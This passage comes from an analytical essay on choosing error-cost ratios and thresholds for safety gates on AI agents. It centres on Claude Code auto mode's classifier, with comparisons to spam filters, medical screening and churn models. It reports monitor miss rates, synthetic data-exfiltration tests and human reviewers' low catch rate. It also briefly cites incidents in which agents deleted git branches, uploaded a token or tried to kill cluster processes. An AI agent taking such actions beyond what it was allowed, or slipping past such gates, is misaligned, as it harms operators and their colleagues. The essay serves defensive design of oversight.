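These ratios assume that the test set has the same mix of actions as real use. On a test set with equal classes, the example gate's F1 of 0.87 implies a ratio of 1.3. At a base rate of 5% in real use, there are 19 harmless actions for each harmful one, so raising the false-block rate by one percentage point produces 19 times as many errors as raising the miss rate by the same amount. Choosing a gate by its F1 on the balanced test set therefore treats one miss in deployment as being as bad as about 25 false blocks, or about 1,300 if the base rate is 0.1%. F1 can overweight misses in this way on a balanced benchmark, although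 it tends to underweight them on a natural mix.

### The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode

The gate in Claude Code shows how much this matters in practice. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported error rates for two versions of the gate, stage 1 alone and the full pipeline. Stage 1 is a fast filter that answers yes or no in a single token and is prompted to err on the side of blocking. The full pipeline adds a second stage, which reasons step by step about each action that stage 1 flags and makes the final decision. Because the second stage receives only flagged actions, it can remove false blocks but cannot catch anything that stage 1 missed.

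| | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic did not publish a base rate, so the next table combines its error rates with four assumed base rates. The last column gives the cost ratio above which stage 1 alone has the lower expected loss.

| Assumed base rate | F1, stage 1 alone | F1, full pipeline | Stage 1 is better if r is above |
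|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.905 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.285 | 778 |

When half of all actions are harmful, stage 1 alone has a higher F1 than the full pipeline. The full pipeline has the higher F1 once fewer than about 39% of actions are harmful, and at a base rate of 0.1% its F1 is 13 times as high. Only the base rate differs between the rows; the gates are the same. Balanced accuracy is higher for stage 1 at every base rate (0.925, compared with 0.913 for the full pipeline).

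The last column is calculated from error counts. Among a million actions at a base rate of 0.1%, 1,000 are harmful. Stage 1 alone would miss 66 of them and make 84,915 false blocks, while the full pipeline would miss 170 and make 3,996 false blocks. Using stage 1 alone therefore prevents 104 misses but adds 80,919 false blocks, or about 778 for each miss prevented. The full pipeline's F1 of 0.285 implies that a miss is only as bad as 6 false blocks, while balanced accuracy implies that it is as bad as 999, so F1 is higher for the full pipeline and balanced accuracy is higher for stage 1 alone.

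Under a utility matrix, the best policy at this base rate depends on r as follows:

- Below about 5, allowing everything has the lowest expected loss.
- From 5 to 778, the full pipeline is best.
- From 778 to about 14,000, stage 1 alone is best.
- Above that, blocking everything is best.

A cost ratio above 778 is plausible for auto mode because a false block there usually does little harm. According to Anthropic, Claude receives the reason for the block, reconsiders and usually finds another way. Assuming that takes 20 seconds, 778 false blocks would take a little over four hours, and some misses take far longer than that to repair. But each false block does more harm when there are many of them. Auto mode stops and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and if no person is available it ends the session. At stage 1's rate, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after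 about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 for the full pipeline. A matrix with one fixed value for B omits this added harm, so it makes stage 1 alone look better than it is.

The figure of 778 is also much less certain than it looks. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, but the miss rates come from 52 harmful actions, which Anthropic selected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A miss rate of 17% is about nine of those 52, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. One version missed only about five more actions than the other. If the difference had been three, the break-even ratio would have been about 1,400 instead of 778.

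The break-even ratio depends on the kind of harm too. Anthropic also tested both versions on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the system. Stage 1 missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. With those miss rates and a base rate of 0.1%, the break-even ratio would be about 2,075.

### Thresholds chosen by F1 in two datasets

Two studies from 2026 use real model outputs to compare the threshold that maximizes F1 with one chosen for cost. Neither study is about agents' actions.

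Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Jev, the commercial model that Sharma and colleagues also used. Jev picked which of five intents, such as playing music or deleting a list, matched a user's request. If its confidence reached a threshold, the system accepted the answer without review; otherwise, a person reviewed it. They chose the threshold on 1,000 Portuguese requests and measured the results on 1,000 others.

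Their F1 uses the opposite positive class. A true positive is a correct answer that the gate accepts, a false positive is a wrong answer it accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer it sends for review. The false positive is therefore the dangerous error, and (2 − F)/F is the weight on needless reviews.

The F1-best threshold accepted 97.2% of the answers, including 39 wrong ones, and sent 14 correct answers for review. Those counts give an F1 of 0.97. At that F1, accepting one more wrong answer lowers the score slightly less than sending one more correct answer for review. Brom and Weigang conclude that this threshold is wrong wherever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than a review.

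They also calculated costs for a case where a wrong action costs 10 and any review costs 1. A justified review still costs 1, so H is 10 − 1 = 9, and B is 1. The matrix rule therefore accepts answers with a confidence above 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%.

| Policy | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| Review everything | 1.000 |
| Accept everything | 0.530 |
| F1-best threshold | 0.418 |
| Matrix rule, 90% confidence | 0.248 |
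| Threshold with the lowest cost on the first 1,000 requests | 0.234 |

Brom and Weigang report the last two costs, and the others follow from their counts. Compared with accepting everything, the F1-best threshold saved about 40% as much as the matrix rule. Their choice of positive class is part of the problem. If they had counted a wrong answer sent for review as the true positive, the same decisions would have an F1 of 0.35 and an implied ratio of 4.8, much closer to the true ratio of 9. Choosing the threshold that maximized that version of F1 would have led to a stricter gate.

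The second study, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026), found a larger gap. Roy audited a popular dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, which researchers use to predict who will cancel. The company sends each flagged customer a retention offer that costs $50. If it fails to flag a customer who then leaves, it loses 24 months of that customer's charges. The results below are for 1,409 test customers.

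| Threshold | Total cost | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.50 | $311,496 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| F1-best, 0.38 | $213,283 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Cost-best, 0.04 | $59,300 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

These figures imply that each missed customer costs about $1,600, so r is about 31, whereas an F1 of 0.63 implies an r of 2.2. The formulas also predict Roy's thresholds fairly well. They put the threshold that maximizes F1 at 0.31 (half the best F1) and the one that minimizes cost at 0.03 (1/(1+r)). Roy found 0.38 and 0.04.

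Sending the offer to all 1,409 customers would have cost $70,450, so about 93% of the roughly $154,000 saving was available without any classifier. The F1-best threshold cost three times as much as flagging everyone. The table also comes from a single random split with an unusually large gap between the two thresholds, equivalent to $109,000 per 1,000 customers. Across five splits, Roy found an average gap of $77,646, though the cost-best threshold was cheaper every time.

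The cost matrix also makes the generous assumption that every customer who would have left accepts the offer and stays. Roy concedes that flagging about 75% of customers, as the lowest-cost threshold does, is not practical. A gate on an agent can run into the same limit if people have to review the actions it blocks. Roy reports that flagging only as many customers as the budget allows, starting with those at highest risk, recovers most of the savings.

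### When balanced accuracy is the right measure

Some classifiers measure how common a behaviour is rather than decide individual cases. For example, a developer might have a model judge thousands of responses from two chatbots to find out which one breaks a policy more often. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy is a well-founded metric for choosing such a judge.

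Suppose a chatbot breaks the policy in a share x of its responses. The judge flags a share TPR of the violations, which is its recall, and a share FPR of the acceptable responses. The violation rate it measures is

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x).

If two chatbots' true violation rates differ by Δx, the measured difference is (TPR − FPR)·Δx. The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks every true difference to 60% of its size, and a judge with a J of 0 shows no difference. F1 depends on the share of violations in the judge's test set, but the measured difference does not, so that share should not affect the choice of judge.

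Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges and 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Misses | False positives | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 36 | 69 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Judge A makes 64 more false positives than judge B and 16 fewer misses, which is four extra false positives for each miss avoided. At judge B's score, F1 weights one miss the same as 3.2 false positives, so B has the higher F1. At this base rate, balanced accuracy weights one miss the same as 11 false positives, so A has the higher balanced accuracy. If the two chatbots had true violation rates of 5% and 10%, judge A would measure a difference of about 3.1 percentage points and judge B about 2.5.

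The proof covers the size of the measured difference but not random noise. Judge A flags more responses overall, which makes its measured rates noisier. For chatbots with violation rates around 8%, this noise nearly cancels A's advantage, and detecting a given difference would take almost the same number of responses with either judge. The case for calling A the better judge, as Collot and colleagues do, is therefore weak for behaviour this rare.

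They also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, each with three judges and five chatbots. In 75.2% of them, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the chatbots best. Macro-F1 did so in 70.7%, accuracy in 67.5% and F1 in 61.7%. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate independently from between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than chance. Such a judge tends to reverse the ranking of the chatbots, but it can still have a fairly high F1 if it flags nearly everything. The gap between the measures would probably be smaller among judges that a developer would consider using.

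The argument also requires the judge to have the same error rates on every chatbot. Collot and colleagues warn that this condition fails if a judge favours responses from its own model family. They recommend checking the individual error rates alongside balanced accuracy, and mention that safety teams may want very high recall on violations.

When a judge measures a violation rate, a wrong verdict on one response does no harm by itself, and a researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured rate afterwards by solving the equation above for x. That correction can't undo a gate's mistake, because a command the gate wrongly allows will already have run.

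*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* makes the same distinction for a test of cognitive impairment. One of its cutoffs flags as many people as have the condition, so false positives and false negatives are about equal in number and cancel out in the total. The paper recommends this cutoff for estimating how common impairment is, but not for screening or diagnosing patients, because the two errors usually have different consequences there.

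If judges A and B were gates facing the same mix of cases, the choice between them would depend only on the four-to-one exchange. An operator who considers a miss worse than four false blocks should use A, and any other operator should use B.

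## Where do the numbers in the matrix come from?

An operator choosing between those two judges only has to know whether a miss is worse than four false blocks. Setting a threshold requires an estimate of r, the harm from a miss (H) divided by the harm from a false block (B). The operator can estimate H and B from past incidents, ask people how many false blocks they would accept to prevent one miss, or look at how many false blocks real classifiers add for each miss they prevent and decide which of those trades are worth making.

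### Losses from past incidents

An operator that logs its agents' misbehaviour can add up the resulting repair time, lost work and any payments to other people. Anthropic keeps such a log internally but gives no amounts. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster or attempted migrations on a production database.

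Near misses belong in the estimate too. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The gate stopped it, but an operator can still estimate the loss the agent would have caused. If 300 GPUs had each lost 12 hours of work at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the loss would have been $10,800, plus the engineers' time.

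H covers only the loss that a block prevents. If a blocked agent does the same damage by another route one time in three, H is two thirds of the damage. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical parallel, a drug with a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking for patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, but if it prevents 20%, that threshold falls to 5%. In the same way, a block that reliably prevents harm justifies a lower threshold than one the agent often works around.

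A log leaves out damage that nobody noticed or traced to the agent, so it tends to put H too low.

### Asking for an exchange rate

An operator without records can ask the people the gate would affect how many needless blocks they would accept to stop one harmful action. The answer is r. If a team says 50, the gate should block any action with at least a 1/51 chance of harm, or about 2%.

In medicine, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold probability, which is the risk of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment, and treat it as evidence of how the patient weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means four men without cancer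 for each man with it. Rearranging the threshold formula gives this ratio as r = (1 − t)/t, where t is the threshold probability.

An operator who asks how many blocks in total are acceptable to stop one harmful action has to subtract one to get r, which counts only needless blocks. Vickers and colleagues describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer. The threshold is 10%, but r is 9, because one of the ten biopsies finds the cancer. Asking for both an acceptable number of needless blocks and a probability threshold is a quick check for consistency. An engineer who would accept 50 needless blocks to stop one harmful action, but would also let through a command with a 5% chance of harm, has given conflicting answers, since the second implies an r of at most 19.

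People can also disagree for good reasons. A patient with young children may want a biopsy at a lower risk than an older patient who doubts the value of early detection. Some researchers therefore fix a range of acceptable thresholds in advance. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert, which correspond to values of r from 19 down to about 2.3.

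### Exchanges that a classifier actually offers

Some people find it easier to judge a concrete trade-off than to state a ratio. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* compares a model for predicting significant prostate cancer with a fixed cutoff on an existing test. At a 25% threshold, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional cancers. At 30%, it avoided 65 but missed six more cancers. Raising the threshold therefore spares 21 more men a biopsy, six of whom need one. That is 15 needless biopsies avoided for six missed cancers, or 2.5 for each. Anyone who considers a missed cancer worse than 2.5 needless biopsies would prefer the 25% threshold.

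The earlier comparisons of gates involved similar trade-offs: about 9 extra false blocks per violation caught in *ScopeJudge*, and 778 per miss prevented in auto mode at an assumed base rate of 0.1%. An operator who would accept the first trade-off but not the second has put r between 9 and 778, and that range may be precise enough to make the decision.

### Spam filters and the weight of a lost message

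Early research on spam filters shows how a weight can be based on what happens after a block. The worse error here is blocking a legitimate message, so r is below 1. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues) tests a filter that uses a message's words to estimate how likely it is to be spam. The paper considers three ways of handling blocked mail.

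| Treatment of a blocked message | Spam messages that one lost legitimate message is worth | Threshold for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 | 99.9% |
| The filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address | 9 | 90% |
| The same, ignoring the sender's extra work | 1 | 50% |

They rejected the F-measure for this purpose because they could not easily relate its weighting factor to these costs.

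The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. At weights of 1 and 9, the filter consistently did better than no filter, and its best versions cut the total loss by factors of 5.7 and 3.9 respectively. At a weight of 999, two of the four versions had more than four times the total loss of no filter, even at their best settings. Their published precision and recall imply that each blocked only two legitimate messages. Those two errors counted as much as letting through 1,998 spam messages, and each version had caught only about 355.

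The other two versions first reduced words to their base form. They did better than no filter at only one of the 14 vocabulary sizes tried, 300 words, where they blocked no legitimate mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could find that setting in practice, and concluded that the filter was not safe enough to use if it deleted what it blocked. The same technique was useful when senders of blocked mail were asked to resend it. Changing what happened after a block made the filter more useful than any of the refinements they tested did.

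*An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000), a companion study on personal mail, includes the keyword filter from Microsoft Outlook 2000. The filter's published precision and recall imply that it blocked 13 of 618 legitimate messages and let through 226 of 481 spam messages. Without a filter, the loss would be 481. With the filter, the loss is 239 if each blocked legitimate message counts as much as one spam message let through, 343 if it counts 9 times as much, and 13,213 if it counts 999 times as much.

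### Costs that differ from one action to the next

A single value of H averages over harms of very different severity, from overwritten scratch files to wiped databases. If each action has its own H, the matrix implies blocking when p·H ≥ (1 − p)·B, where p is the probability that the action is harmful. When p is small, (1 − p)·B is close to B, so the rule is approximately to block if the probability of harm times the resulting loss exceeds the loss from a false block.

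*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that estimates the probability of an error in each tool call and multiplies it by a consequence between 0 and 1. The consequence starts from a fixed severity for the tool, based on factors such as write access and data sensitivity, and is adjusted for the call's scope, such as the number of records or the amount of money. The controller then runs the call, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or asks a person, whichever has the lowest total of remaining expected harm and cost of checking. The available options depend on whether the call is reversible. For example, the controller can't use a sandbox for an irreversible call.

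Zhang and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, on runs of 20 actions each. They gave every method below the same options and the same compute limit.

| Calls ranked or chosen by | Runs with serious harm | Average total harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability times consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
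| Full CASEL controller | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

Taking consequences into account cut serious harm by roughly half or more. Compared with the full controller, ranking by the simple product sends 0.78 more actions per run to a person and prevents serious harm in 1.2% more runs. That is about 65 more approvals for each harmful run avoided. Going from there to ranking by consequence alone takes only about 17 more approvals for each additional harmful run avoided, but total harm rises because it lets through more small errors, which the table's first column does not count. The number of approvals per error avoided is a reliable measure only if the errors are of similar size.

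The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each check works, including that human approval removes 96% of errors, so it can rank methods but is little help in estimating harm in practice. It does show that underestimating the stakes is dangerous, since the share of runs with serious harm rose from 7.02% to 18.8% when Zhang and colleagues halved every consequence estimate. This is probably partly because the simulated controller could refer an action to a person only if its estimated consequence was at least 0.55, so it would never do so if no estimate exceeded 0.5.

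Anthropic grades severity on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to production, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic had a model apply this scale to sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since deleting a database is not a mistake if the user wanted it deleted.

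These grades are ranks, so an operator can't use them directly as H. A 10 is less than one and a half times a 7, but leaking a company's source code may be thousands of times worse than deleting some rows. Suppose an operator values the harm of a 0 at 3 minutes, a 7 at 50 hours and a 10 at 50,000 hours, and values a false block at 3 minutes. The ratios of harm to false block are then 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and the thresholds are 50%, 0.1% and 0.0001%. No current gate is likely to give scores fine enough to use the 0.0001% threshold.

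### Hard denials as an unlimited cost

An operator may prefer a fixed rule for such actions. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes two kinds of block in Claude Code, soft denials and hard denials. An explicit request or a written exception can override a soft denial but not a hard one. If force pushes are soft-denied, "force-push this branch" permits one, but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration (sending code or secrets to an outside destination), and organisations can add other hard denials.

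In a matrix, a hard denial corresponds to an unlimited H, which pushes the threshold 1/(1+r) down to zero. Taken literally, this would make the matrix useless, because every gate with any chance of a miss would have an unlimited expected loss. All such gates would tie, and the only acceptable policy would be to switch the agent off. A hard denial avoids this problem because it applies only after the classifier has decided that an action belongs to the forbidden category, and from that point no benefit can outweigh the block.

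The classifier can still fail to recognise the forbidden action. An earlier version of the full pipeline missed 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic exfiltration attempts. If an operator can describe the action as a text pattern, they can use a stricter rule that blocks matching commands before they reach the classifier. The user can still get around a hard denial by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand, so the unlimited penalty applies only to the agent.

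### What follows a false block

B depends on what the agent and its user do after a block. In auto mode, the agent usually retries once. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and involves the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it resumes once the user approves the action.

So in a long session, at least one block in 20 interrupts somebody. Suppose a retry takes 20 seconds and an interruption takes 10 minutes. Interruptions add an average of 30 seconds per block, so B is 50 seconds. If the user has gone out and the agent waits two hours, B rises to 6 minutes and 20 seconds. The 778 false blocks from the comparison of auto mode's two stages add up to 82 hours instead of four. A miss then has to be much worse before the stricter stage is worth using alone.

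False blocks also come in clusters. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, so one misunderstanding can produce three blocks in a row. An operator should measure B on real sessions instead of scaling up the loss from one retry.

In March 2026, auto mode ended a run with no user attached when the run reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action now does not run and the agent keeps working. This does less harm than ending the run if the action was optional, but if it was essential, the user may come back to a job with a step missing.

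### Users who switch the gate off

Friction also does indirect harm by leading users to turn off safeguards. According to figures for June 2026 that Anthropic published in August, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which skips almost all checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Most of these people were avoiding permission prompts rather than false blocks by a classifier, so the figures don't show how many false blocks it takes for users to turn a classifier off.

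Even a modest effect could reverse a comparison between gates. According to Anthropic's March figures, stage 1 alone stops 93.4% of harmful actions and the full pipeline stops 83%. If stage 1's extra false blocks drove more than 11% of users to bypass it, and those users' agents proposed harmful actions as often as anyone else's, stage 1 would stop fewer harmful actions than the full pipeline would.

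An operator can add this effect to the cost of a false block. Let q be the chance that one false block leads a user to switch the gate off, and N the number of actions that then run unchecked. With a base rate of π and a miss rate of m, the full cost of a false block is

B + q·N·π·(1 − m)·H.

The cost of a false block now includes H, so the cost ratio cannot exceed 1/(q·N·π·(1 − m)), however harmful a miss is. Suppose one false block in 5,000 leads a user to run the next 10,000 actions unchecked, 0.1% of actions are harmful, and the gate would have missed 17% of the harmful ones. With these invented numbers, the ceiling is about 600. The ratio therefore cannot reach 778, and the full pipeline is better than stage 1 alone for any H. An operator who cares only about preventing harm still has a reason to avoid false blocks, because they lead some users to run actions unchecked.

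### How much a wrong ratio loses

In *From Prediction to Decision*, Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model trains on the wrong costs. They used simulated card transactions, of which about 0.11% were fraudulent, and a cost matrix in which the loss from a missed fraud grows with the size of the transaction. They trained one model directly on the matrix. They trained the other only to predict fraud, then applied the matrix rule to its probabilities. They then varied the true penalty for blocking a legitimate transaction from a quarter to eight times the value used in training. The table gives utility per 1,000 transactions.

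| True penalty, relative to the training value | Trained on the matrix | Matrix rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The model trained on the matrix kept its lead throughout, so training on outdated costs did little harm. But Golgoon and colleagues recalculated the threshold from the true penalty each time. The drop in utility from 1.26 to 1.09 therefore came from the higher penalty for blocking a legitimate transaction, not from a mistake, and the other model's utility fell by the same amount.

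Their matrix counts a blocked fraud as a gain of the full stake and a missed fraud as a loss of the full stake, so H is about twice the stake. If blocking only lets the bank keep its money, this counts the same loss twice and distorts the ratio. Elkan's single baseline prevents this kind of mistake.

If the gate's scores are calibrated, we can calculate the loss from a wrong threshold. Suppose the true r is 10, so the gate should block any action with at least a 9.1% chance of harm. The last column gives the extra expected loss on the worst-affected action, measured in false blocks.

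| Ratio the operator uses | Threshold | Actions decided wrongly | Largest extra loss on one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | allows those from 9.1% to 50% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16.7% | allows those from 9.1% to 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 4.8% | blocks those from 4.8% to 9.1% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.99% | blocks those from 0.99% to 9.1% | 0.89 |

If r is wrong by a factor of two, the error does less damage than one false block on any action, because it changes only decisions that were close. Setting r too high never does more damage than one false block per action, while setting it far too low can do as much damage as many false blocks. A high guess is still not safe, because it makes the threshold too low. That may affect many more actions, since those with a low chance of harm are usually far more numerous.

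When the choice is between fixed gates, a rough estimate of the ratio r is often enough. At the assumed base rate of 0.1%, any r from about 5 to 778 favours auto mode's full pipeline. An operator who guesses 300 when the true ratio is 1,000 picks the wrong gate, but the expected loss is only about 15% higher than with the right one.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Critics of cost matrices can fairly object that much of the matrix rests on guesses. Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can act on a prediction without a threshold. A model that reports a 40% risk doesn't help anyone decide what to do unless they can say whether 40% is high or low. Any threshold implies a cost ratio, and so does choosing a gate by F1, so operators use a ratio even if they decline to pick one.

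This reply shows that some ratio is unavoidable, but not which ratio is right. Invented penalties should be labelled as invented, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do this well in *TUPLE-Bench*. Their benchmark tests whether models that return probabilities along with an answer reveal private information, and how much the probabilities help whoever receives them. In two of its three tasks, the penalty is 10 for sending a case to the wrong place, 2 for a review by a trusted person, and 0.4 for a clarifying check. They call these "authored benchmark units" and warn that the results do not describe the costs of a real deployment. With these penalties, a review is worthwhile if the chance of sending the case to the wrong place is above 20%. If the penalty for a review were 4, that threshold would be 40%.

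Returning the full output instead of only the chosen answer lowered the average cost in all 27 combinations of model and task, by between 10% and 76%. It also lowered the cost under all six sets of prices tested. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on one invented matrix, although the size of the saving does.

### Harms without a price, and rare disasters

An operator who gives an agent access to patient records accepts some chance of a leak in return for the agent's work, even if the operator never writes down how many needless blocks would be as bad as a leak. Some people will refuse to give such a number, and they may be right that no amount of lost time makes up for a leak. The practical solution is to keep such harms out of the average. The operator can forbid the category outright or set a limit on its miss rate, count its misses separately, and use the matrix for everything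 else.

Rare disasters cause a different problem because they can make up most of the average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions lose the operator one hour each and the last loses 10,000 hours. The average H is 11 hours, and a single action accounts for 91% of it. That weight is correct, because the disaster really is most of the expected loss, but it makes H hard to estimate. An incident log with 100 entries has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and the operator would then estimate H at one hour, which is 11 times too low. If the log contains one disaster, the estimate is 101 hours, which is 9 times too high.

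It helps to give each kind of action its own H, so that the possibility of a wiped database lowers the threshold for database commands but not for editing a text file. The operator still has to estimate how bad the disaster would be from its likely consequences, not from the log. Sometimes it is easier to make the disaster smaller. A tested backup reduces H for every command that could wipe the database, whatever the gate's miss rate. A loss that would close the company should count for more than its amount in money, because the company could not make it up later.

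### Who sets the costs and who pays them

The two lower weights in the spam study differ only in whether the sender's time is counted. Androutsopoulos and colleagues used 9 if the recipient takes the sender's extra work into account, and suggested that 1 may be acceptable if the recipient does not care about it. Leaving out the sender's losses changes the ratio ninefold, even if the filter, messages and errors are the same.

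A user who sets a loose threshold for an agent can likewise save time at the risk of a colleague losing work. In one of the cases Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. False blocks can also affect some people more than others. Golgoon and colleagues note that declined payments may cause more friction for some groups of customers than for others, and recommend checking each group separately before deployment.

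A matrix puts the assumed losses in writing, where the people who bear them can object, but it can't make an operator count other people's losses. An organisation can also decide who may change the assumed losses. In Claude Code, a developer can't remove a rule that the organisation has set centrally, but a developer's own exception can override one of the organisation's soft denials. A company that wants to protect other teams' data from a hurried developer therefore needs a hard denial or a rule that applies before the classifier.

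## What changes when the gate can also ask a person?

In many agent systems, the gate can allow an action, block it, or hold it and ask a person whether to run it. This third choice adds a row to the matrix. The row's values depend on how much time a question takes and how often the person answers correctly.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake. A question then costs the same amount, C, whether the action is harmful or harmless. Written as losses, the matrix is:

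| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | H | 0 |
| Ask | C | C |
| Block | 0 | B |

The expected loss is still pH for allowing and (1 − p)B for blocking, and asking has a loss of C. Asking is therefore better than allowing when p is above C/H, and better than blocking when p is below 1 − C/B.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, assigns a loss of 1 to a false block, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, the gate should allow actions with less than a 0.5% chance of harm, ask about those between 0.5% and 50%, and block the rest. Without the option to ask, it would block anything above about 1%, so asking mostly replaces blocking. For an action with a 20% chance of harm, the expected loss is 0.8 from blocking and 0.5 from asking.

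DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the lower threshold for a model that can either act on its own answer or pass the case to a person, and they also assume that the person is always right. They then told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, without saying how bad an error or a question would be, and let them choose. GPT-5-mini passed half of its cases to a person when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while four other models passed on half of theirs at 91% or higher. Under the formula, GPT-5-mini's choices imply that asking a person is nearly half as bad as an error, and the other four models' choices imply that it is less than a tenth as bad. An operator who leaves the choice to the model doesn't know what value of C/H it is using, and the same is true of the cost ratio r.

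### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Let d be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and g the share of harmless ones. Asking now has an expected loss of

C + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)gB.

Comparing this with the other two rows gives new thresholds. Asking is better than allowing when

p > (C + gB)/(dH + gB),

and better than blocking when

p < ((1 − g)B − C)/((1 − d)H + (1 − g)B).

The first threshold can be higher than the second, in which case asking is never the best choice. There is room for questions only if

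d − g > C/B + C/H.

The left side is the reviewer's Youden's J, which has to exceed 0.505 with the eBay costs. Reviewers who approve everything or decide by coin flip have a J of 0, so asking them is pointless even if it costs almost nothing.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic published the largest test of human reviewers in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

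Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the testers. Even if they never refuse a harmless command, asking them is better than allowing the action only when the chance of harm is above 3.7%, and better than blocking it only when that chance is below 0.57%. No action meets both conditions, so with the eBay costs the gate should never ask. Asking these testers would be worthwhile only if a question cost less than about 13% as much as a false block.

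The overlap between the two sets of answers supports the same point without assigning utilities to outcomes. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the classifier blocked. If the gate had asked them about those commands instead of blocking them, and they had answered the same way, they would have stopped only 137. Asking about the 116 commands the classifier allowed would have stopped six more.

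The 13.6% figure may not apply to human reviewers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no codebase of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they also knew that someone was evaluating them. Each saw a single dangerous command with no warning from a classifier, and people may look harder at a prompt that a gate has flagged. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while a gate that can ask would mostly send people the doubtful ones.

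Production data point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some requests critically. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He points out that the classifier still lets 11% through, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

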